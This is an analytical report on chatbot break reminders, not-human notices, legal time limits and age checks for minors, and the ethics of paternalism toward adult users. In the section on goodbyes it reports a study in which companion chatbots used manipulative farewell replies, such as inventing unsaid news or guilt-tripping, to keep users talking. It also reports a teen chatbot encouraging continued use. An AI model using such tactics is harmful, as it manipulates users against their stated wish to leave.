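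This is good evidence that cutting out AI can help people who are not emotionally attached to it, but weaker evidence for break reminders. Most reminders would at best lead someone to spend a day away from the chatbot, which is what the control group did in this trial. Loneliness fell more among people who had been ChatGPT users for longer, but the trial did not test whether long sessions do more harm than short ones.

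Other studies suggest that session length may be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI with others who were not. The groups differed in how often they used chatbots and how their use had changed over time, but not significantly in session length. The paper notes that legislation has focused on long sessions. An earlier survey of companion users, *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), also found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Someone who opens the app for three minutes 40 times a day may be more dependent than someone who talks for two hours on Sunday, but only the second person is likely to see a break reminder.

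The evidence over longer periods is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly because those users had less contact with people. Chatbots may crowd out relationships, but people whose friendships are failing may also turn to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but those who left may have differed in ways the correction missed.

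None of this evidence supports describing chatbot use as an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the studies do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

### Whether reminders make people stop

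No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders in a chatbot lead people to stop chatting, or whether they feel better afterwards. In *Safety Nudges*, the closest study, participants used nudges during their ordinary conversations for two weeks, answered surveys and gave feedback on individual messages. Surveys and feedback can show which messages people find useful or irritating. But a person may agree with a message and keep typing, so a test of break reminders would also have to record when people leave.

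Online gambling offers better evidence about behaviour. In a 2015 study in *Frontiers in Psychology*, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games, in a sample of 1.6 million sessions. Nearly all players who saw either pop-up continued, but 0.67% stopped after a simple message and 1.39% after a fuller one, which told them among other things that few people play for so long.

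Chatbot users might respond more readily than gamblers because they are not trying to win back money, or less readily because they may be halfway through a task, whereas a gambler can stop between games. Either way, the gambling result is a reason not to assume that people who see a message will act on it.

The evidence from smartphones is thinner. Sarker and Dey (2025), in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use*, surveyed 109 people and found that 19.3% would not use any app that limited their phone use, because they disliked the restriction or found such apps annoying. The researchers then built an Android app that used notifications and charts to make people more aware of their habits, and they describe the results of a three-week experiment as proof of concept. The refusals are more informative than the experiment, because they show that many people who object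 to limits will not install reminders themselves. Default reminders will reach these people but irritate some of them.

None of this shows how quickly people get used to a chatbot's reminders. Many probably do, because the message hardly changes and the same click removes it every time. The user who complained on the forum about ChatGPT's reminders had only become annoyed by them. Showing reminders less often or varying the message might preserve their effect, but a company would need to follow users for months to find out.

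The effect of a break reminder also depends on what people do after they stop. A reminder probably helps someone who closes ChatGPT at two in the morning and goes to sleep, but not someone who switches to a companion app. Zhao and colleagues blocked the alternatives, which an ordinary reminder cannot do, so their participants had more reason to turn to other people.

A pop-up asking whether it is time to stop could also feel like a dismissal if a user has just started to describe suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's announcement does not mention holding the reminder back during such conversations. Waiting until the danger has passed would be sensible, but the product would then need a classifier to detect the risk as well as a timer.

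Companies could answer most of these questions cheaply by randomly assigning adult users to no reminder, the current reminder or one with a short delay. They could then compare how soon people leave, how much they use the chatbot the following week and how lonely they report feeling. The risk to participants would be small, since the companies already change these features without asking users. Outside researchers cannot run the same test on ChatGPT at the scale a company could.

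### When apps discourage goodbyes

A company that earns more when people stay has a reason to make its reminders ineffective. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They chose this moment because many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing it. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in the three datasets they examined, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

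The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers sorted the replies by hand. PolyBuzz tried to keep the user with an emotionally manipulative reply in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, never did so. The behaviour therefore seems avoidable, but the test does not show whether the other companies designed it or their models learned it from training or from characters that users had written.

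To see whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| How the chatbot answered the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
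| Said it had one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Described grabbing them by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer before they left | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complained that they were leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Said it existed only for them and needed them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. The reply that hinted at something left unsaid made people curious, while the others often made them angry, which led them to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that about three-quarters of these users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

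The extra time was short, at most about a minute and a half on average, and the participants barely knew the chatbot, so the experiment cannot show that such replies cause lasting dependence. In a later part of the study, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so companies may lose by using them. The finding still matters for break reminders because a user who accepts one may well say goodbye to the chatbot. If the chatbot then says it has something to tell them, it can undo the reminder within seconds. A rule against manipulative farewells would probably protect such users better than another pop-up, without any drawback for them.

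General chatbots have different incentives, and De Freitas and colleagues did not test ChatGPT. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe long term. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee and chats all night may cost the company money, so a reminder to stop for the evening does not obviously conflict with its interests. Advice to use the chatbot on fewer days would conflict with them, but the pop-up doesn't give that advice.

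### What the laws require

California and New York both require reminders at three-hour intervals, but for different users and partly for different purposes. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours of continuing interaction. The reminder must suggest a break and state that the chatbot is not human. For adults, the law doesn't require repeated reminders, only a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human.

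New York's companion law requires operators to tell users of any age, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The law does not require operators to suggest a break. According to *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, the notice must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

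In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a shorter interval in its draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft would have required services to prompt adults as well as children to pause after two hours of continuous use. A service that detected signs of excessive reliance would also have had to remind the user that they were talking to AI.

A fixed interval is easy to check, which is its main advantage as law. An inspector can leave a chat open for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. But no study supports three hours over one or five. A teenager who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every night would never reach the threshold, although that adds up to more than ten hours a week. The statutes also don't specify how long a pause must be before a conversation counts as new. If an operator restarted the count after ten idle minutes, few users would see the three-hour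 message.

California's duty is still easy to justify for minors. The message interrupts a child only briefly, and a three-hour session may well displace sleep or homework whether or not it makes the child lonelier. The duty covers only users whom the company knows to be minors, so a teenager who claims to be an adult may get no reminder. A repeated break reminder for adults would be harder to justify while nobody knows whether it works, especially if they could not turn it off.

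### The dispute over not-human reminders

Few people object to telling users that a chatbot is not human, because the notice can prevent deception. The dispute is over repeating it to users who already know, in the hope of making them less attached. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo criticised this policy in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They accept that reminders may be useful in some settings, but argue that the reminders could be ineffective or harmful for people who deliberately seek a chatbot's company.

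The first objection reported in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* is that the reminders tell people what they already know. The article cites several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached despite knowing what they were talking to.

They also think that reminders could increase attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, tease them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so reminding them that the chatbot is not human could deepen their attachment by encouraging them to confide more. It could also lead them to share more private information.

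The most serious concern is that reminders may distress users. Some people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is not a person, which researchers have called a bittersweet paradox. Telling isolated users every three hours that their only confidant is not human may make them feel more alone. In the worst case, Campos-Castillo warns, someone may think of dying as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. She told Higley that two teenagers who died after talking regularly to chatbots had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community whose members try to move to alternate realities. She added that it is unclear whether the teenagers' interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both.

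This argument rests on related research and individual cases. Nobody has randomly assigned chatbot users to receive not-human reminders and measured their attachment or distress, so neither the harm nor the benefit has been tested. If users already know the chatbot is not human, it is also not obvious why a reminder would make them confide more. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that knowing a painful fact is different from being reminded of it during an intimate conversation. That is plausible, but it supports their worry about distress better than their worry about disclosure.

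Users may know a chatbot is software and still become unsure whether it feels anything. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot raised people's belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings by about 5 points out of 100, compared with a cold one. Most still did not believe it, and a single conversation had no such effect. Fang and colleagues also found that people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were more dependent on it, though this was only a correlation. Telling users that the chatbot cannot feel emotion would address that belief more directly than telling them it is not human. It would also be more painful for someone who hoped the chatbot cared about them.

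The reply applies more strongly to people who are losing touch with reality, and perhaps to young children, who may be less certain of what a chatbot is, than to adults who chose an AI companion knowing what it was. New York requires the repeated notice for all of them, while California requires it only for minors. California's approach suits adults better, but it does not remove the danger for isolated teenagers, and the cases that worry Campos-Castillo most involve teenagers.

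Changing when reminders appear could reduce the risk without removing them. Laestadius wants research into when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them, and expects them to do less harm when the conversation is not emotionally intense. A company could show a reminder at the start of each session, when it interrupts nothing, and hold back later ones while the user is in distress. Under a rule that requires a reminder at least every three hours, the operator would have to show one on time even if the user were in distress.

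## Time limits and locked settings for minors

Break reminders let users decide whether to stop. California's Adam's Law gives that decision to parents when the user is under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. New York followed in October with a law that sets no time limits but restricts how a chatbot may behave.

### What Adam's Law locks

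The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company that lets children use a companion chatbot to give them four default settings. The chatbot may not draw on earlier conversations in new ones, and it may not send push notifications. A continuous session may last at most one hour, and the child's daily use of all the company's companion chatbots may total at most two hours. Only a parent using an account linked to the child's can change these settings. Parents must also be able to shut off access for a child under 16.

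Legislators amended the bill until late August, so older summaries can be inaccurate. The table compares the enacted law with the June version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

| | Bill as amended on 25 June | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Session limit | One hour on a single conversation | One hour of continuous use |
| Daily limit | Two hours | Two hours across the company's companion chatbots |
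| Memory | Chats deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Off by default, with exceptions for safety and looser rules from age 16 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off |
| Telling a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable after a credible, imminent threat of self-harm, unless telling the parent could seriously endanger the child; the company may offer a direct helpline connection instead |

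Under the June wording, a child might have restarted the session timer by opening a new chat. The final wording prevents that, but it does not define how long a break must be before a new session begins. If a company let children back after five minutes, the daily limit would be the main restriction on their use. That limit applies to each company separately, so a child who has used up two hours on ChatGPT can move to Gemini.

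The memory rule may matter more than the time limit, because teenagers can more easily become attached to a chatbot that remembers their secrets. Companies may still keep information needed for a child's safety. From age 16, they may also let teenagers reopen old conversations, provided the company does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. Companies also appear free to turn memory on by default for this age group if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening other safeguards. OpenAI supported the bill and argued in a letter to Newsom that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns (OpenAI, 2026). The company has a commercial interest in this argument, because memory also gives users a reason to stay, but the argument is still a good one, since detecting hints spread over several chats requires keeping some record of them.

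The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. This should rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

One part of the law may temporarily leave children with less protection. It replaces California's three-hour reminders for known minors with periodic notices at no fixed interval. The repeal of the old reminders has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most new California laws do. The new notices begin six months later.

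The parental lock also creates a problem for emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents. The law still treats them as children, but their parents don't qualify as parents who can lift the limits. Read literally, it leaves a 17-year-old who lives alone with nobody who can do so.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched its own version of these protections, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings and classifiers within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

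NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that teenagers see a break reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Teenagers and parents can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats open in a mode that gives hints and questions before answers. A filter for sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* reports that when OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, a parent with a linked account could turn off such protections.

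Parents can enforce a time limit with Quiet Hours, but only if they have linked accounts with their teenager and chosen the hours. For other teenagers, the main check on long use is the break reminder, and they can continue after seeing it. Adam's Law instead imposes a limit by default and lets parents relax it. A teenager who chats without pausing would reach California's limit half an hour before ChatGPT's current reminder appears.

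When a teenager unlinks from a parent now, the parent's Quiet Hours should no longer apply. From July 2027, however, the law will require an unlinked teenager's account in California to return to the one-hour and two-hour limits.

### The October test and OpenAI's answer

On 7 October 2026, the advocacy group Common Sense Media published a critical test of the product. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes more than 4,000 prompts. Testers sent a set of prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, they confirmed that their accounts were in the new teen mode and sent the same prompts again.

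ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But it failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that testers thought necessary across several mental health conditions. It also fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of the five most severe harms. More than a dozen new accounts linked to parents produced no alert when testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

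The locked settings had gaps too. During Study Hours, a student could leave study mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, or skip the tutoring with a button labelled "Show me the answer". Over many days of testing, accounts registered to adults never moved into the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Maxwell (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* that the report also found ChatGPT still encouraged children to keep chatting.

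The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

That could explain the missing alerts, since an account can be in teen mode before its link to a parent is working. It does not obviously explain the missed crisis referrals, which don't require a parent, or the easy exit from study mode. It also cannot explain why the adult-registered accounts stayed in the adult version. Staff review serious cases before OpenAI alerts a parent, so reviewers may instead have assumed that messages from brand-new accounts were tests. The Institute could settle the main dispute by publishing when each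 account's controls became active and repeating the alert tests.

Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests, and earlier in 2026 it worked with OpenAI on a California ballot measure about chatbots before they halted the effort. It also helped develop New York's bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed three weeks after the test appeared. These ties do not invalidate the results, but they are a reason to give more weight to specific, reproducible failures than to the overall rating.

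### Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat

Character.AI went further than OpenAI or California, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited these conversations to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Teenagers could still use the characters for more structured activities, such as making videos and stories. To enforce the change, the company introduced its own age-prediction model and outside age checks.

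The withdrawal came while families were suing Character.AI. In January 2026, the company and Google settled several cases over minors' use of its chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

Ending the conversations removes the risk of attachment more reliably than an hourly limit. It also takes a confidant away from teenagers who are already attached, so the notice and gradual reduction mattered. Some of these teenagers probably moved to apps with fewer safeguards.

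Other companies may also bar children. Under Adam's Law, a company that does so avoids most of the duties and mainly has to check ages and publish how it checks them. That may suit a company whose characters flirt with adults, but if general assistants barred children, teenagers would also lose a study tool.

### New York's restricted features

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists 12 "unsafe" features (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). They include encouraging self-harm, secrecy or drug abuse, and producing sexual content. The list also covers the chatbot's manner, so it may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, offer personal opinions, or ask about the user's emotions unprompted. It also may not use health details or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous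 session.

The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive answers, including general assistants. It exempts tools for employees and tools that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as customer service. A company may offer the restricted features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know that the user is a minor. An adult who has not completed a check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.

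The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a memo from a New York employers' group, objected that an earlier version of the bill defined a minor by what the company knew, while another clause made companies check everyone's age. The final text keeps both parts, which can work together only if adults have to prove their age to get the ordinary product.

The vague wording is a more serious problem. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. If a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, a cautious company might treat the chatbot's answer as a personal opinion. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so companies have reason to be cautious.

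The 12-hour rule could even weaken crisis support. A girl might write on Monday that she has chosen a way to kill herself, then ask on Tuesday for directions to a bridge. OpenAI designed its safety summaries to connect such messages. California's memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's list has none. The attorney general can issue regulations, and one of the first should add a clear safety exception.

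### How a company decides who is a child

The simplest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth. This barely intrudes on users' privacy, but a child can lie. New York therefore accepts a user's own statement only when the user claims to be a minor.

California relies mainly on an age signal from the device. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027, the person setting up a device enters the user's age. The operating system or app store then sends each app the user's age bracket. The company learns little else, and nobody has to upload a passport. But the signal will be wrong if the age was entered incorrectly or if a child borrows a parent's tablet. If a chatbot company cannot get an age this way, Adam's Law refers it to the age determination required by California's law on addictive social media feeds. A company can also skip age checks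 and give everyone the child protections.

Age prediction needs no action from the user. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's model uses the age of the account, the hours of use, usage patterns, conversation topics and any stated age. This can identify a child who lied about their age at sign-up, but it requires analyzing what every user writes about and when.

The model's mistakes can be estimated in the same way as a distress classifier's. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. If a tenth are minors, and the model identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of adults, it would correctly place about 90 million minors in the teen version, miss 10 million and misplace 9 million adults, more than the population of New York City. About 91% of its flags would be right, far more than for a suicide classifier with similar error rates, because minors are much more common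 than users in crisis.

An identity check is usually more accurate, but it requires the most from the user. OpenAI has used an outside company, Persona, to check a live selfie or an identity document. New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it.

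### An adult under a child's rules

Suppose a 23-year-old is studying for a high-school equivalency exam. She opens a new ChatGPT account, uses it mainly on weekday evenings, and asks about algebra and essay structure. All of this also fits a teenager, and OpenAI's model estimates that she is under 18.

If ChatGPT moves an adult into its teen version, she sees study prompts and break reminders, which she may not mind. But the chatbot also becomes more cautious when she asks for help with a love scene in a story, and she cannot turn the filter off. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that she can verify her age and ask ChatGPT to remove the teen protections. If the check succeeds, she returns to the adult version. If she does not want to give a company an image of her face or her driving licence, she stays in the teen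 version.

After July 2027, the same mistake could restrict her more, because a Californian account treated as a child's must also have the time limits, and she has no linked parent to raise them. The age signal from her phone should help, since it identifies her as an adult without a document. But if a company chose to give everyone the child protections, she could get out of the locked defaults only once the company actually knew she was an adult.

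If she moved to New York, she would face restrictions unless the model's age prediction counted as an approved age check, even if the prediction was correct. Without an approved check, the chatbot could not use what she wrote last week about her dyslexia to explain today's reading exercise.

Adults misclassified as minors must give up some privacy to regain choice over their settings. This would be fairer if the product told users immediately that it had classified them as minors, offered an age check that required no document, and kept their account settings in the meantime. Users who do not know about the classification may conclude that the chatbot has become worse.

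### What gaming limits achieved

No published study has tested a mandatory time limit on chatbots. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from video games in China and South Korea.

In 2019, China limited players under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues compared play before and after the change, using records of more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts rather than players' own reports. After the rules began, an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week. The researchers considered this increase too small to matter, but they found no sign of the intended fall. An analysis of China's stricter 2021 rules, which allow minors one hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays, did not change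 the conclusion.

The study's main weakness is that its records did not show players' ages. If minors made up a fifth of heavy players and half of them cut back, heavy play would fall by only a tenth overall, and growth among adults could hide that drop. The data also came from only one part of the games industry. The study therefore rules out a large fall in heavy play across these games, but not a useful fall among children. A Chinese industry body reported in 2022 that more than three-quarters of minors played for less than three hours a week. That suggests the later rules had some effect, but the industry had an interest in reporting success, and children playing on an adult's account are easy to miss.

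In 2011, South Korea began banning children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. Choi and colleagues studied the ban's effects in a 2018 paper in the *Journal of Adolescent Health*, using a national survey of tens of thousands of students a year. Adolescents' internet use fell slightly soon after the ban and then rose again, and the researchers found no lasting practical effect. Many teenagers were moving to phone games, which the ban largely didn't cover, and some played under a parent's identity number. The government abolished the ban at the start of 2022 but kept a system that lets families choose their own hours.

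The Korean ban on night-time gaming also led to children being shut out of a game entirely. In 2021, the building game Minecraft became adults-only in South Korea because Microsoft had moved players to an account system that admitted only adults there. Excluding children was simpler than blocking them for a few hours each night, as the ban required.

### How far gaming resembles chatbot use

Teenagers can get around limits on chatbots and games in similar ways, by borrowing an adult's account, creating a second one or switching to another service. Switching may be easier with chatbots, because any general assistant can help with an essay, while a player may want the game their friends are playing.

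A successful limit may affect children who play games and children who use chatbots differently. A child who stops gaming at 9 p.m. loses some fun and perhaps gains sleep. A child who stops chatting may lose a distraction, a tutor or someone to confide in. Gaming rules are based on the idea that time itself is the danger, but the harm from a chatbot depends heavily on what it writes. A 20-minute conversation that encourages self-harm is far worse than three hours of French practice.

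The gaming studies are therefore better evidence about evasion than about wellbeing. They suggest that California's default will not greatly reduce total chatbot use. The default could still help children who would accept a limit but would never set one, including those whose parents do not know the controls exist.

### What teenagers may lose

In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI stated that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. OpenAI is lobbying for teenagers' continued access, and its figure is a share of teenagers, not of the time they spend. It would include a boy who asks one chemistry question and then talks about his loneliness for six hours. Still, it shows that a limit on companion chatbots will interrupt a lot of schoolwork.

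The Business Council argued that restrictions would most harm students from poorer households who use AI in place of a private tutor. Under Adam's Law, parents can raise the limit in exam week, but only if they have linked an account and have time to manage it, so students with the least help at home may find the limit hardest to change.

The law does not exempt study time. An exemption would reduce this loss but would be hard to enforce. If a student can leave study mode by deleting a prefix, they can start with algebra and soon be talking about anything. A separate study tool that refuses other subjects would be easier to exempt, but less useful to a student whose real obstacle is anxiety about the exam.

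Two hours a day is usually enough for teenagers who cannot seek help at home to ask a chatbot about an abusive parent or an unwanted pregnancy. Losing access altogether is the greater danger, because a controlling father could use the required parental controls to cut off a 15-year-old who has started asking whether the father's behaviour is normal. Adam's Law lets chatbots give children information about abuse and neglect, but a child whose parent has blocked the chatbot cannot get that information from it.

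The time limit has no exception for a crisis either. A girl might disclose a suicide plan in the 59th minute and then see the session close. Companies should keep a helpline connection on the screen that replaces the chat, and using it would not count as chatting. They could also warn users ten minutes before the end, so that nobody begins a painful disclosure without knowing how little time is left.

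Parents want more precise controls than time limits. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 12 simulated exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. The parents wanted to shape individual conversations, for example by having the chatbot ask what a child meant, explain a refusal or direct the child to a person. Most also wanted alerts about worrying topics. The sample was small and each exchange was a single question and answer, so the study cannot show whether such controls would work. The controls would also expose more of a teenager's private life to a parent than a time limit does.

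Driscoll and colleagues also cite research suggesting that heavy reliance on restrictions can keep children from learning to regulate their own use. This objection is stronger for a 17-year-old than for a 13-year-old, yet California sets the same two-hour limit for both. The older teenager may go from a locked limit to none on their 18th birthday. The law already loosens its memory rule at 16, and it could also loosen the time limit by letting older teenagers set their own with a parent's agreement.

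## When protecting adults from themselves is justified

Parents lose the power to set these limits when their child turns 18, so a company that wants to protect an adult from their own choices needs a different justification. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that others may compel an adult of sound mind only to prevent harm to someone else: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." This rule, known as the harm principle, still allows people to reason or plead with someone who is making a mistake.

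Mill was writing about compulsion by law and public opinion, but his principle also applies to some extent to chatbot companies. They have much less power, since their users can leave. Still, leaving is hard for someone whose chatbot holds months of private conversations, and a company makes the same decision for hundreds of millions of people at once.

### A woman who writes every night

Suppose a 45-year-old woman lost her father in the spring. Around midnight, when her children are asleep, she writes to a chatbot about him for an hour or more. She picked an older model because she likes its manner, and it can refer back to the stories she has told it. She has written that she misses her father terribly, but never that she wants to die. She is tired at work and sees her friends less than she used to.

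Whether interrupting her would be paternalistic depends on the definition. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes defining an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because whoever does it believes it will do the person good.

The second condition can hold even if the woman doesn't object, because someone who is unaware of an intervention has not consented to it. A hidden change of model can therefore meet this condition. The third condition is harder to apply to companies. If a company closes her chat mainly to avoid a lawsuit, it is not acting paternalistically in this sense, even if it says it is doing so for her wellbeing. Dworkin questions whether the word "only" is too strict, since people often have several reasons for what they do.

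In Mill's best-known example of paternalism, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he doesn't speak their language. Someone who accepts only soft paternalism would stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most associated with the distinction, defended the soft version. Arneson (1998) writes in *Paternalism* that soft paternalism can justify interference only when the person did not choose the action "in a substantially voluntary way".

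Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. If the woman writes at midnight because she thinks it helps her sleep, but it keeps her awake, a weak paternalist may interfere because she is defeating her own purpose. If she knows she is losing sleep and thinks an hour spent remembering her father is worth it, only a strong paternalist would interfere. A chatbot could ask her which case applies, since a classifier cannot distinguish them.

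### What each safeguard would do to her

| Safeguard | Her choice | Her knowledge | Her ability to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Almost intact, especially if she can turn reminders off | Complete | One click |
| Visible switch to another model | She loses her chosen model for that reply | She knows who wrote the reply | She can object or leave, but only afterwards |
| Silent switch | She loses her chosen model for that reply | She doesn't know | None, unless she becomes suspicious |
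| Lockout until morning | She loses the conversation | Complete, if the company explains it | None until it ends |

A break reminder is a typical example of a nudge, a term popularised by economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define a nudge as a change in how people encounter their options that predictably affects behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria may put fruit at eye level, or an employer may enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism because people keep all their options and the nudge is meant to serve goals they already have.

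They also argue that nobody can avoid influencing choices, because any way of presenting options makes some more likely to be chosen. A chatbot's empty message box already encourages the woman to continue, so leaving out the reminder would not make the product neutral. But this doesn't make every influence equally acceptable. Dworkin sets out three objections: people may not know they are being nudged, a nudge may exploit poor reasoning, and some nudges are manipulative.

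These objections largely do not apply to an honest break reminder. The woman can see it, its purpose is obvious, and it tells her how long she has been writing, which she may not have noticed. Dworkin doubts that such measures are paternalistic at all, since a warning label takes away nobody's liberty. A pop-up with a large "Stop" button and a faint link for continuing would be harder to defend, because it would rely on her tiredness instead of giving her a reason to stop.

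A silent switch removes an option that the menu still shows, so it is not a nudge. It is closer to another of Dworkin's examples, in which a husband secretly replaces sleeping pills with cough medicine to keep his wife from harming herself. Such deception may protect people, but it also leaves them making decisions based on false information.

An influence can still work when people know about it. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default choice had the same effect when people knew that someone had picked it for its effectiveness. The result is a counterexample to the usual defence of secrecy, which is that disclosure makes an influence ineffective. Changing models in the middle of a conversation about grief is a different matter, but the result puts the burden on the company to prove that disclosure would stop the change from working.

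Dworkin also suggests a narrower test for hidden nudges, which can be applied to hidden model switches. An influence limits someone's autonomy if, once she learned of it, she would reject it and it would stop affecting her choices. The woman might be glad of a more careful model on her worst nights, or she might be furious. A company can find out by asking her beforehand, which would also make the secrecy unnecessary.

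### The case for stepping in

The case for intervening is strongest when a user's choice is not fully their own. A crisis can impair their judgement, and the chatbot may have helped create their wish to keep talking to it.

Severely depressed people may be convinced that nothing will improve, then change their minds when the depression lifts. Dworkin suggests that because we know we are prone to depression, we would all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide, long enough to find out whether someone is depressed and try to help. If the woman writes one night that she wants to be with her father, this argument justifies asking her directly whether she means to kill herself, even if she would rather change the subject.

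Soft paternalism justifies much less on the other nights. Grief doesn't usually stop people from understanding what they are doing. Soft paternalism also permits a check only while there is something to find out. Once the man at the bridge has shown that he knows about the damage, stopping him every morning with the same warning no longer informs him. If the woman has read a break reminder 40 times and chosen to continue, she learns nothing from the forty-first. A fresh check would be reasonable if something changed, for example if she began to write as though her father were answering.

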